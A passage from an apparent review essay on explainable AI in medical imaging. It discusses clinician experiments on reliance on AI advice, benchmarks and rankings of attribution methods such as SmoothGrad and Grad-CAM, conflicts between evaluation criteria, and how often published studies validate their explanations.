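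When the advice was right, physicians diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly with boxes and 85.3% with typical X-rays. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The boxes also led physicians to agree with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they felt in their diagnoses, so a survey of their opinions would have missed the 7.5-point difference in accuracy.

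The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show that boxes are better than no explanation. Radiologists drew the boxes by hand to imitate a good system, so the boxes were coherent by design. Their correctness couldn't be evaluated because there was no network for them to describe.

Ud Din and colleagues mention another experiment with hand-made explanations, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, alone or combined with numerical information, did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. In a study of 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations of a breast cancer model, including maps of the tumour's location, led to lower accuracy than the prediction alone.

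*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites contrary evidence from Senoner and colleagues, who found that experts with saliency maps were more likely to follow correct predictions and more likely to overrule wrong ones, as they should be if the maps are useful. The paper treats this result as proof that maps can help under some conditions. That is a reasonable reading, but a hospital would still have to find out whether its own conditions are among them.

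### A map chosen for correctness

In most of these experiments, the explanations may have failed because they described the model poorly. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) reduced this risk in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They compared 16 attribution methods on a network that grades gliomas and chose SmoothGrad because it reflected the network's decisions most truthfully.

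Thirty-five neurosurgeons in Canada, including 21 still in training, graded the tumours on 25 brain MRI scans. For each scan, they gave their own answer, answered again after seeing the network's prediction, and gave a final answer after seeing the heatmap. Average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, a significant improvement. It rose to 88.5% with the heatmap, which was not significant and amounts to about one more correct grade for every five surgeons.

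The network alone was right on 88% of the scans, so the surgeons with both kinds of help were about as accurate as the network. The surgeons changed their answers only when they disagreed with the network, and the researchers conclude that the prediction helped mainly by making the surgeons' decisions more like the network's. The heatmap didn't help them recognise the network's errors because it gave no explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features. A bright area on a tumour shows where the evidence is, but a surgeon also needs to know which features of the tumour suggest a high grade.

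However, the heatmap had little chance to help in this design, because the network was wrong on only three scans and the surgeons had already answered twice before they saw the map. A fairer test would include more network errors and use separate groups for predictions alone and predictions with maps.

The surgeons also rated each map from 0 to 10 for agreement with their own judgment. Of the four maps the paper shows as examples, one for a correct prediction averaged 3.13 and one for an incorrect prediction averaged 6.65, although the researchers question the reference diagnosis for the latter scan. Two hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but they fit the earlier finding that coherent maps often accompany wrong predictions.

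### Confidence and experience

He et al. tested their explanations of insulin doses on eight clinicians, four junior and four more experienced. Each clinician chose doses for 40 cases in three conditions, at least a week apart. The table compares the clinicians' doses with those of three specialists.

| Condition | Average error, in units of insulin | Confidence, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
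| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The improvement in accuracy from adding the explanation, from 1.01 to 0.89, was not significant. Compared with having no AI, the full system made both junior and experienced clinicians more confident, but it significantly improved accuracy only for the junior clinicians. All the clinicians also saw the same cases and went through the conditions in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

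Other studies also found that experience matters, though not in a simple way. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, boxes shown with correct advice helped radiologists only if the system stated low confidence, and helped other physicians only if it stated high confidence. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found effects that vary with expertise for skin disease. Results from trainees may therefore not apply to specialists, who often decide whether to buy the software.

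### Changing the quality of the explanation

If the five criteria matter to clinicians, explanations that score better on them should lead to better decisions. The most direct way to test this is to keep the prediction the same and change only the explanation.

He and colleagues came close to testing whether better explanations help clinicians. In ten cases, they made the explanations faulty by shuffling which score belonged to which feature, without telling the clinicians. The system's benefit shrank and in places reversed, especially for junior clinicians. Clinicians evidently do read explanations, and faulty ones can make their performance worse.

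But shuffling made the explanations medically nonsensical as well as wrong about the network. Experts had checked that none of them matched even a rare clinical situation, so the clinicians may have reacted only to the nonsense. An explanation that sounds sensible but misdescribes the network is more dangerous, and the experts' check excluded such explanations. The measure of benefit also combined accuracy with confidence, so it could fall because a clinician became less sure, which is an appropriate response to a strange explanation.

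Compactness also varied in the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, who drew tighter boxes when the simulated system stated higher confidence. Because box size and stated confidence always changed together, their effects on physicians can't be separated. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study with 16 clinicians in which class activation maps based on lower-level features led to higher accuracy than maps based on higher-level ones. This suggests that the level of detail matters, but the two kinds of map may also differ in correctness.

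None of these experiments compares maps that look equally sensible but differ in measured correctness, or stable maps with unstable ones. The neurosurgeons saw maps from the most truthful of 16 methods, but none from a less truthful method. It is therefore unknown whether a better deletion score, or a map that stays the same after compression, would lead to more correct diagnoses.

There are good reasons to expect better explanations to have some effect on clinicians' decisions. In their guidelines, Jin and colleagues note that a doctor may reject a correct prediction because an attribution map that misrepresents how the network made it makes the prediction look absurd. A test would need one network, two attribution methods with different correctness scores, and a panel to confirm that the two methods' maps look equally plausible. Researchers would then randomly assign each clinician to one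 of the methods and include enough wrong predictions to measure how many the clinicians catch.

### Maps for developers and auditors

Explanations may be more useful to developers and auditors than the disappointing results with clinicians suggest. A doctor has little time and sees one patient's map, whereas a developer or auditor can examine hundreds of maps, compare groups of patients and alter the images to test a suspicion. The bone-density highlights in the study by Jabbour and colleagues did not correct the clinicians' diagnoses, but someone who saw the same highlight in one elderly patient after another would have good reason to investigate the model before a hospital used it. Zech and colleagues made this kind of discovery when they found the metal token in their X-rays.

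The reply is sound, but it raises the standard for correctness. An auditor who clears a model because its maps look normal can affect every later patient, and the experiments with planted hospital tags showed that attributions can miss a shortcut or suggest one that the model doesn't use. Developers should therefore test the model directly to confirm any suspicion. They can also use a speckled or complicated map if it is correct, whereas a doctor may not be able to.

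*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* argues that explanations can still help clinicians by giving them evidence to justify their own decisions, even if the explanations can't justify the model's output. It also argues that overreliance is not a risk unique to explanations. The experiments above support this second point, because most of the harm from wrong advice came from the predictions alone.

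### Reliability information instead of explanations

Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, argue that doctors mainly need to know how far they can rely on a particular piece of advice. They propose showing "reliability metadata", which would include:

- a calibrated confidence score, meaning that predictions given 80% confidence turn out right about 80% of the time;
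- an alert when the patient's data are unlike those the model was trained on;
- relevant reference cases for comparison.

The proposal addresses the doctor's decision about whether to follow the advice. It also fits the results of Chapagai and colleagues at the hospital in Hanoi, where the model's confidence separated true findings from false ones better than its heatmaps did. They did not test how radiologists would use either, so their results do not show whether doctors would benefit from seeing the model's confidence.

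Some direct evidence supports showing clinicians reference cases. In one of the two studies that Ud Din and colleagues credit with a safety benefit, 16 clinicians' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they were shown similar cases. The review's strongest evidence for example-based explanations is less relevant to clinicians because it comes from an experiment with 118 participants who were not medical experts. They preferred counterfactuals (images altered to change the model's prediction) to two kinds of heatmap, but radiologists might not.

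None of these experiments tested confidence scores in a comparable way. Prinster and colleagues displayed a confidence level chosen at random between 65% and 94%, so it gave no indication of whether the advice was right. Even a calibrated score could fail in the situation that Jabbour and colleagues created, where a model has learned to associate old age with pneumonia. Such a model may assign high confidence to a pneumonia diagnosis in an 85-year-old, and if its training data included many patients of that age, an alert for unusual data would not trigger. Calibration over all patients does not guarantee calibration within each age group, so developers would need to check each group separately.

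Written explanations from language models are another alternative, and their format affects how much they help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to see a diagnosis from GPT-4 alone, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was highest with the reasoning, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, while the list, a format doctors use every day, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The experiment did not test whether the written steps match the computation that produced the diagnosis.

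## Do the criteria agree with one another?

No experiment with clinicians has shown that a higher score on any of the five criteria leads to better decisions, so developers mostly choose between attribution methods by comparing scores. This makes sense only if the scores measure the criteria accurately, and it helps if a method that does well on one criterion does not do badly on another.

### How researchers test a measure

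The most direct test compares a measure with an outside standard. Suppose radiologists rank four attribution methods 1, 2, 3 and 4. A measure that ranks them 2, 1, 3 and 4 has a rank correlation of 0.8 with the radiologists, and one that ranks them 4, 3, 1 and 2 has a correlation of −0.8. A high correlation shows different things depending on the standard. Radiologists can judge whether a map makes medical sense but can't see what the network computed, so their agreement supports a measure of coherence but not one of correctness.

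A measure of attribution methods should also not depend mainly on the network. Suppose two methods have deletion areas of 0.30 and 0.32 on one network and 0.60 and 0.62 on another. The choice of network then accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the scores. Anyone who compared the first method's 0.30 in one paper with the second method's 0.62 in another would attribute to the methods a difference that comes mostly from the networks.

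Finally, the measure has to give similar results when researchers repeat it. Infidelity uses random changes to the image, so its score varies slightly between runs. If two methods differ by 0.01 and repetition alone moves a score by 0.02, the difference doesn't show which method is better on this measure.

Different measures of the same criterion should also agree. According to Gevaert and colleagues, Tomsett and colleagues tested this in 2020 by correlating the scores of several measures meant to assess the accuracy of explanations. The scores depended heavily on details such as whether a test replaced removed pixels with zeros or noise, and the measures did not seem to capture the same property. Gevaert and colleagues found the same with more measures, more attribution methods and eight image datasets. They also found that results on one dataset, including those of the weight-randomisation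 test, often did not hold on another, so they recommend recalculating the measures for each use.

### Seven measures on brain scans

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (*Medical Image Analysis*, 2026) compared seven measures with outside standards, checked whether they depended on the type of network, and examined how stable they were and how much computing they needed. The researchers used eight attribution methods and several types of network on two prediction tasks, with brain scans from UK Biobank and ADNI, a large American study of Alzheimer's disease.

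Three outside standards were meant to capture clinical relevance: voxel-based morphometry (a statistical technique that compares brain tissue between people point by point), the association between each brain region's volume and what the network predicts, and the judgment of expert radiologists. Many widely used measures had a negligible correlation with this clinical evidence, and several depended significantly on the type of network. Only one measure did well throughout. The paper calls it "Robustness" but defines it as the stability of explanations across random training initialisations, which is consistency across training runs.

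The paper concludes that this measure is a good proxy for clinical validity and trustworthy AI. The claim about clinical validity is easier to accept than the one about trustworthy AI, because all three standards concern the brain or expert opinion rather than the network's computation. The result therefore supports using consistency across training runs as a stand-in for coherence, which would be useful because radiologists' time is expensive, but it doesn't show that the consistent maps are correct.

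There is a plausible reason for the connection. If a disease shrinks the hippocampus in most patients, nearly every network will learn to use the hippocampus, and a good attribution method will highlight it every time. Features that only one network learned will vary from run to run and are less likely to appear in a radiologist's assessment.

But maps can be consistent because the networks share a shortcut. If most patients with Alzheimer's disease were scanned on one machine, every network might learn to recognise that machine, and correct maps would consistently highlight its traces in the scans. A method can also be consistent because it largely ignores the network, as an edge detector does, so researchers who use this measure should combine it with a weight-randomisation test.

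The other measures' negligible correlations with morphometry also do not prove that those measures are bad. Even a perfect measure of correctness could be uncorrelated with morphometry if some of the networks relied on something other than the affected tissue.

Few published studies have collected the data this measure requires. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review of 75 studies, cites only two that varied the random start.

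### Thirteen methods on head and neck cancer

To see whether the criteria conflict, researchers need to apply measures of several of them to the same maps. Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction*, did this with 24 measures: ten of correctness, five of continuity, three of compactness and six of coherence. Their network estimated how soon a patient's cancer would return or the patient would die. They trained it on CT and PET scans of 488 patients and tested it on 163 others. Given two patients, it identified the one with the earlier event about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

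Each measure ranked 13 attribution methods from 1 (best) to 13. The table gives the average ranks of seven of them. DeepLIFT compares the network's activity for the patient with its activity for a baseline, and passes the differences back to the input. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines, and DeepLiftSHAP does the same for DeepLIFT.

| Method | Correctness | Continuity | Compactness | Coherence |
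|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 4.5 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.7 | 10.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.7 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.7 | 5.0 | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| DeepLiftSHAP | 7.2 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| Expected gradients | 7.7 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| Plain gradient | 8.4 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 4.7 |

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were among the top three on every criterion except continuity, where integrated gradients came last. Across all 13 methods, average ranks for correctness and continuity had a correlation of −0.77, so methods that described the network more accurately tended to be less stable. Compactness and continuity were also negatively correlated (−0.61). Compactness and coherence were positively correlated (0.68), while correctness and coherence were almost uncorrelated (−0.11).

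Ma and colleagues attribute the instability of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT partly to their reliance on a single fixed baseline. In the versions that use many baselines, continuity improved from 10.4 to 3.2 for integrated gradients and from 9.4 to 5.2 for DeepLIFT, which fits this explanation. However, correctness worsened from 4.7 to 7.7 and from 4.7 to 7.2, respectively. Some of that loss may come from the tests, because a test that replaces removed parts of the scan with zeros favours a method that also uses zeros as its baseline.

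The coherence ranks need more caution because the network's input was the average of the CT scan, the PET scan and a mask marking the tumour, and the mask makes the tumour brighter. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all favour bright areas if the baseline is black. These three methods came first, second and third for coherence, and also for compactness. The brightness of the input could explain part of both results, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the network's ability to locate features.

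The correctness ranks are the least certain. Each method's rank varied widely across the ten measures, with standard deviations of 3.5 to 5.0 places. Assigning the 13 places at random would give a standard deviation of 3.7. Each method's average rank is therefore uncertain by more than one place, and the small differences between the top methods mean little. The three compactness measures agreed much better, as expected, since they need only the attribution map.

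Ma and colleagues took their ranking procedure from LATEC, a benchmark introduced in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). LATEC applied 20 measures to 17 methods on ordinary images, three-dimensional volumes and point clouds, for a total of 7,560 combinations. Expected gradients had the best overall balance of correctness, continuity and compactness in LATEC, but on the cancer scans it excelled only at continuity.

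### Eleven methods on three networks

The network may matter as much as the type of scan. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attribution methods on three networks: the convolutional ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and the image part of CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with text. The study used everyday photographs from ImageNet and ten MedMNIST collections of small medical images.

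Five of the six measures that Kowsar and colleagues used were insertion, deletion, infidelity and two versions of the performance information curve, which restores highlighted regions to a blurred image. They class the curves as measures of localisation, but the curves don't use an outline of the disease and are closer to insertion. The sixth was maximum sensitivity, the measure of continuity that Yeh and colleagues described. An average over all six is therefore mostly a score for correctness.

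The table shows which method had the best average rank for each type of image.

| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
| CT | Plain gradient and Blur IG | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Eye | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
| Microscopy | Plain gradient and SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Occlusion |
| Skin | Guided Backpropagation | Guided Backpropagation | Occlusion |
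| Ultrasound | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | Occlusion |

(Blur IG is a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image.)

Some of these wins could easily be due to chance. If six measures ranked 11 methods at random on one collection, the best method would have an average rank of about 3.9. The three ultrasound winners had average ranks of 3.67 to 4.00 on a single collection. The two winners on CT for ResNet-50 averaged 4.83 over three collections, and with random rankings the best method would average about 4.8. Grad-CAM's lead on photographs and eye images for ViT-Base is more convincing, with averages of 2.17 and 2.67.

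The ranks also differ between parts of *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. For ResNet-50 on photographs, Grad-CAM has an average rank of 2.67 in the summary but 4.50 in the detailed results, behind Guided Backpropagation at 3.83. The two information curves have identical values in every row of the detailed results, so one measure counts twice. On two of the medical collections, one of tissue and one of the retina, ResNet-50 also assigned nearly all test images to a single class, so no curve could distinguish the methods there.

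### Correctness and continuity in the same benchmark

Kowsar and colleagues conclude that correctness and continuity are distinct properties that researchers must measure separately. Yeh and colleagues had shown that smoothing can improve both, but in Kowsar and colleagues' tests, methods with low infidelity often had high sensitivity. On photographs, the correlation between the methods' infidelity and sensitivity even changes sign between networks, from −0.73 for ResNet-50 to 0.18 for ViT-Base and 0.66 for CLIP. SmoothGrad contributes to this reversal because it had the worst sensitivity on both ResNet-50 and CLIP, but the lowest infidelity on ResNet-50 and the highest on CLIP.

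However, infidelity is weak evidence for the conclusion because the researchers rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. Infidelity uses a map's attribution values to predict a change in the model's output, and rescaling removes the unit and sign of those values. This may be why infidelity hardly differed between methods, a result that Kowsar and colleagues interpret as the methods being similarly correct.

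Insertion depends only on how an attribution ranks the pixels, so rescaling the attribution doesn't affect it. For ResNet-50 on photographs, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad had the best insertion areas, 0.63 and 0.56, but were the two least stable methods. The third-best, a combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, had an area of 0.50 and was one of the most stable. These results are better evidence that a method can do well on insertion without being stable, and that a method can do well on both.

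Occlusion's stability is harder to interpret. Its sensitivity on ResNet-50 was exactly zero for photographs, which may indicate a problem in the calculation. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the zero to occlusion's fixed, non-random window, but the plain gradient involves no randomness either, and its sensitivity was 0.48. Occlusion was also the least stable method on two of the CT collections, with sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.74.

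The medical images also limit how useful the benchmark is to a hospital. Standard MedMNIST images are 28 pixels wide, and the researchers enlarged smaller images to 224 pixels. At that scale, the 10 × 10 occlusion window covers little more than one original pixel, so hiding it may barely affect the prediction. The fine border of a mole or a small nodule would already be lost in the original image, so no attribution method could highlight it.

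Kowsar and colleagues scored only images that the network had classified correctly, to avoid explaining near-random predictions. They acknowledge that explanations of wrong predictions matter in medicine. A doctor who consults a heatmap doesn't know whether the prediction is correct.

The results show that the best method can change from one transformer to another, but they don't isolate the reason. The paper argues that the differences between ViT-Base and CLIP come from their training, because both have the same design. However, the supplement lists a version of ViT-Base with patches 16 pixels wide for the photographs, while CLIP's patches are 32 pixels wide. For the medical images, the two networks came from different projects that had adapted them in different ways.

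### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM across the studies

The results for these two popular methods seem to contradict each other from one study to the next.

| Test | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer tasks on brain scans (Siegel and colleagues) | Found the target in 99% to 100% of cases | Found it in 0% to 84%, depending on the target |
| Outlines of objects in photographs (Siegel and colleagues) | Lower share of attribution on the object | Higher share |
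| Deletion on ECGs (Arends and colleagues) | Area under the curve fell to 0.50 | Fell only to 0.92 |
| Retraining on ECGs (Arends and colleagues) | Most consistent of 12 methods | Varied most from case to case |
| Retraining on chest X-rays (Arun and colleagues) | Least repeatable of eight methods | Passed for pneumonia but not for collapsed lung |
| Average rank on ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP (Kowsar and colleagues) | 1st, 11th and 7th | 4th, 1st and 2nd |

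This is partly because the methods can represent different things. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where a network trained on photographs has combined edges into parts and parts into whole objects. Siegel and colleagues point out that a white-matter lesion is a group of unusually bright points, with no parts to combine, so the last layer may not be the right place to look for it. Grad-CAM's grid is also coarse, so a small brain structure can be lost within a few cells, whereas SmoothGrad scores every point of the scan.

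How the maps are processed before scoring also matters. Siegel and colleagues blurred every brain map slightly and kept only the highest 1% of its values. This removes much of the speckle that makes SmoothGrad's maps hard to read, whereas Grad-CAM maps are already smooth. They ignored the sign of the scores for brain scans but discarded negative scores for photographs. They tested several cutoffs and found little difference from the best one for each method, so the cutoff alone is unlikely to explain why the order reversed on photographs.

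The two retraining studies also used different similarity measures, SSIM for the chest X-rays and ordinary correlation for the ECGs. A similar difference may explain a disagreement about continuity. Repetto and colleagues, using SSIM, found SmoothGrad the most stable method under deliberate changes. Kowsar and colleagues used maximum sensitivity, which is based on the distance between maps, and found SmoothGrad the least stable of the 11 methods on photographs for all three networks they tested. On retinal scans with ResNet-50, however, it was the second most stable. Random noise can't fully explain SmoothGrad's instability on photographs, because the combination of SmoothGrad and integrated gradients also uses random noise and was much more stable.

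Kowsar and colleagues suggest that the network matters because averaging over noisy copies removes meaningless fluctuations from a convolutional network's gradients but disturbs a transformer's, which already have a coherent spatial pattern. They did not test this directly. Their explanation would fit the breast MRI study, in which Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods on a transformer, but that study did not include SmoothGrad.

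Even closely related methods can perform differently. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of medical imaging research, reports a 73% overlap with radiologists' markings of lung nodules for Grad-CAM++ and 41% for Grad-CAM. In *A Quantitative Evaluation Protocol for Assessing the Clinical Usefulness*, however, Chakroborty and Liu (2026) found Grad-CAM++ unstable and poorly aligned with clinical relevance on MRI scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease. Plain Backpropagation and Guided Backpropagation were more consistent and prioritized regions known to matter in the disease. A developer who chose Grad-CAM++ for brain scans because it did well on nodules could therefore get poor results.

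The choice between SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM sensibly depends first on the network and the size of the evidence it is likely to use. SmoothGrad has performed better for convolutional networks that look for small changes in the brain, while Grad-CAM is a reasonable first candidate for transformers. In both cases, a known-answer task on the same type of scan would be more informative than either method's average benchmark rank.

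### Pairs of criteria that conflict

Some of the disagreements above come from faulty measures and would disappear with better ones. Others would remain even with perfect measures, because the criteria require different properties. The table lists the main conflicts, including one with consistency across training runs.

| Criteria | Why they conflict | Study that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and coherence | If the network relies on something a doctor considers irrelevant, a truthful map looks wrong. | Qiu: the method that located chest findings best under a strict threshold was the least faithful of three. |
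| Correctness and continuity | Averaging over many baselines or inputs steadies a map but can hide how the network responds to this patient. | Ma and colleagues: versions with many baselines were more stable and less correct. |
| Correctness and compactness | A network may use evidence from a large part of the scan, which a small map leaves out. | Majib and colleagues: they rejected the method with the highest faithfulness gain because its maps were too diffuse. |
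| Completeness and compactness | Showing everything that contributed takes more space. | *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*: Grad-CAM++ kept more of the network's confidence than Grad-CAM but covered more of the image. |
| Completeness and correctness about small changes | Scores that add up must account for the whole path from a distant baseline, not just the network's behaviour near the patient. | Bilodeau and colleagues: complete, linear methods can do no better than guessing at the effect of a change. |
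| Compactness and continuity | A small bright spot loses all its overlap when it moves slightly, while a broad area keeps most of it. | Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar: the broad maps of Grad-CAM were more stable than the fine maps of integrated gradients. |
| Correctness and consistency across training runs | Equally accurate networks can rely on different features that carry the same information. | Caraker and colleagues: no complete ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable. |

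## How often medical studies check their explanations, and what guidance asks

Researchers encounter these conflicts only if they measure more than one criterion, and few medical studies measure any. Reviews of the field report that between 0% and 24% of studies checked their explanations. These figures differ partly because the reviews searched for different papers and counted different things as a check.

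### What the reviews counted

The highest share comes from *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, which covers 75 peer-reviewed studies of brain scans. Of these, 26 did not validate their explanations, 31 did so only qualitatively, for example by comparing the highlighted brain regions with those in earlier papers, and 18 did so quantitatively. These counts concern "biological validity", or whether an explanation matches the disease, so they describe coherence. Even the 18 studies may not have tested whether their explanations accurately describe the network.

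Even 24% probably overstates how often researchers check ordinary heatmaps. Seven of the 18 studies used generative models, which can make an image of a diseased brain look healthy and show what changed. Only five used methods the review classes as gradient-, perturbation- or backpropagation-based.

Four of the seven studies had an unusually good reference. For people who developed Alzheimer's disease between two scans, the researchers aligned the scans and subtracted one from the other to show where the brain had changed. The generative models matched this reference much better than class activation mapping, Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients. That is a good reason to use them to map the disease, but weaker evidence that they explain a network's diagnosis. A network may need only part of the damage to make its diagnosis, and a correct attribution would then highlight only that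 part.

Fewer studies tested other criteria. Of the 75 studies, 62 did not test "robustness", here meaning stability under different training data, image processing or model settings. One study measured continuity, by slightly altering 50 images. It was also the only study credited with testing "selectivity", a measure of correctness based on whether removing the highlighted regions changes the prediction most.

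*Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* gives a lower figure, 10 of 124 medical-imaging studies (8%), but is unclear about what those ten studies did. The review describes them in one place as using human-centred validation and in another as the only ones that formally evaluated explanations with defined metrics. Its table of the ten describes only two as user studies. For three others, it lists only accuracy or similar performance measures, which may measure the classifier rather than its explanations.

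The search was also narrower than the review's title suggests, because it combined explainable AI with the phrase "medical image segmentation", the task of outlining structures in a scan. The review states that this phrase did not restrict its scope, but the search could easily have missed a paper on pneumonia heatmaps that never mentions segmentation. The yearly counts add up to 110 papers, not 124. The review compares its finding that 92% of studies used no formal metrics with 76% in an earlier survey. The two surveys selected papers differently, so the higher figure doesn't show that practice has become worse.

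Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026) documented their search more fully in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a review of dental research. They searched six databases in April and May 2026 and narrowed 1,252 records to 61 studies. Grad-CAM was by far the most common method. Researchers in 56 studies checked whether the explanation highlighted sensible anatomy, mostly by eye, and only six studies mainly used a formal localisation measure. None tested faithfulness, and one measured clinicians' trust.

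The count of zero depends partly on how a formal test of faithfulness is defined. Two of the dental studies used ablation, which removes a component and records the effect, and eight calculated other properties of the explanations, but Al-Hammad and colleagues did not count any of this as a formal test. A broader definition might have produced a few positive cases, but they would still have been a small minority.

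Only two of the 61 dental studies tested their model on data from another institution or location. Al-Hammad and colleagues point out that a model could stay accurate at a new hospital while relying on different features there. Researchers should therefore re-evaluate both the accuracy and the explanations at the new hospital.

| Review | Studies | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* | 75 | Numerical comparison with a biological reference | 18 (24%) |
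| *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* | 75 | Removal of highlighted regions (selectivity) | 1 (1%) |
| *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* | 124 | Formal evaluation with defined metrics | 10 (8%) |
| Al-Hammad and colleagues | 61 | Formal localisation measure as the main evaluation | 6 (10%) |
| Al-Hammad and colleagues | 61 | Formal test of faithfulness | 0 |

In their general review, Nauta and colleagues found that about one in three papers introducing an explanation method relied on anecdotal evidence alone, meaning a few examples for readers to inspect. In neuroimaging, 57 of 75 studies validated their explanations only qualitatively or not at all. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a qualitative check against published findings can be more careful than a few sample heatmaps, and because the papers have different purposes. Someone who proposes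 a method has to show that it works, whereas a medical researcher usually applies an existing method and may assume that others have tested it. That assumption is risky because the best method depends on the network and the type of scan.

Tests of correctness also seem rare outside imaging. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, on detecting cognitive decline from speech, found only five studies with a formal technical evaluation, one of which measured faithfulness. Four studies, however, removed features to validate their explanations, which is close to a test of correctness. Many medical models have no explanation to check. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 18.8% of the studies included any form of explainability, and most of those relied on Grad-CAM-style heatmaps.

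### What a fuller report would contain

Hsu and Yu (2026), in *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, used MRI scans of 235 patients with glioma, 188 for training and 47 for testing. One network outlines the tumour, and a second model predicts survival in days from that outline, sometimes along with the patient's age and the extent of surgery. Hsu and Yu explained the first network with GradientSHAP and compared the location of the attributions with experts' outlines of the tumour and with the network's own outlines. The comparison with the experts' outlines is a test of coherence.

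A report that gives the share of attribution inside the tumour should also give the tumour's area. If the tumour covers 5% of the image and receives 40% of the attribution, it receives eight times what it would if attribution were spread evenly over the image. But these scans have the skull removed and a black background around the brain. If the brain covers 40% of the image, spreading attribution evenly over the brain alone would put 12.5% in the tumour, and the observed 40% is only about three times that. The report should therefore state whether it used the whole image or only the brain for comparison.

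High overlap is also less surprising for this network than for a classifier, because the network's task is to outline the tumour. To cover the other criteria, a report would need deletion, insertion and weight-randomisation tests, maps of slightly altered scans, a measure of the map's size, and a check that the scores add up to the change in output.

The attributions explain the tumour outline, not the survival prediction. A doctor who saw the heatmap next to a predicted survival time could easily think it explained that prediction. This matters because the best survival model was wrong by an average of 252 days, about 57% of the median survival that the study cites for glioblastoma, the most aggressive type. Hsu and Yu say this is not clinically actionable. They also report using a single split of the patients and not fixing the random seeds when training the survival models.

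### Four criteria from researchers at the US regulator

Guidance could make fuller reports more common. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, proposed a framework for explanations in AI-based medical devices. All four authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such devices. The later journal article, *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), keeps the same four criteria:

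- Consistency is whether similar inputs get similar explanations, which is continuity in the Co-12 sense.
- Plausibility is agreement with a reference such as an expert's outline, which is coherence.
- Fidelity is agreement with the model's internal workings, which is correctness.
- Usefulness is whether the explanation helps a clinician do a particular task, and measuring it requires a study with medical professionals.

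Developers would report the results on a two-part scorecard. The first part describes the method and software, the intended user and task, and situations where the explanation is known to fail. The second gives the measurements. The framework sets no passing thresholds, so developers have to choose and justify one for each application.

Lago and colleagues demonstrated the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were synthetic, they knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the radiation dose, which would be unethical with patients just to test a heatmap. They compared two methods related to Grad-CAM. Eigen CAM finds the main patterns in the network's feature maps, and Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network to see how much each contributes. The heatmaps changed noticeably with dose and rotation even though the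 network's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM matched the lesions better than Eigen CAM and also scored higher on fidelity.

One of their fidelity examples is hard to accept. When they removed the region with the highest attribution, the prediction stayed the same but the heatmap changed a lot, which they interpret as a sign of higher fidelity. In a deletion test, the unchanged prediction would count against the map, because the prediction evidently did not depend on that region. *Evaluating Explainability* adds a caution, missing from the earlier version, that a change in the model's reasoning may not be the only cause when altering an image lowers accuracy. This is similar to the out-of-distribution objection to deletion tests.

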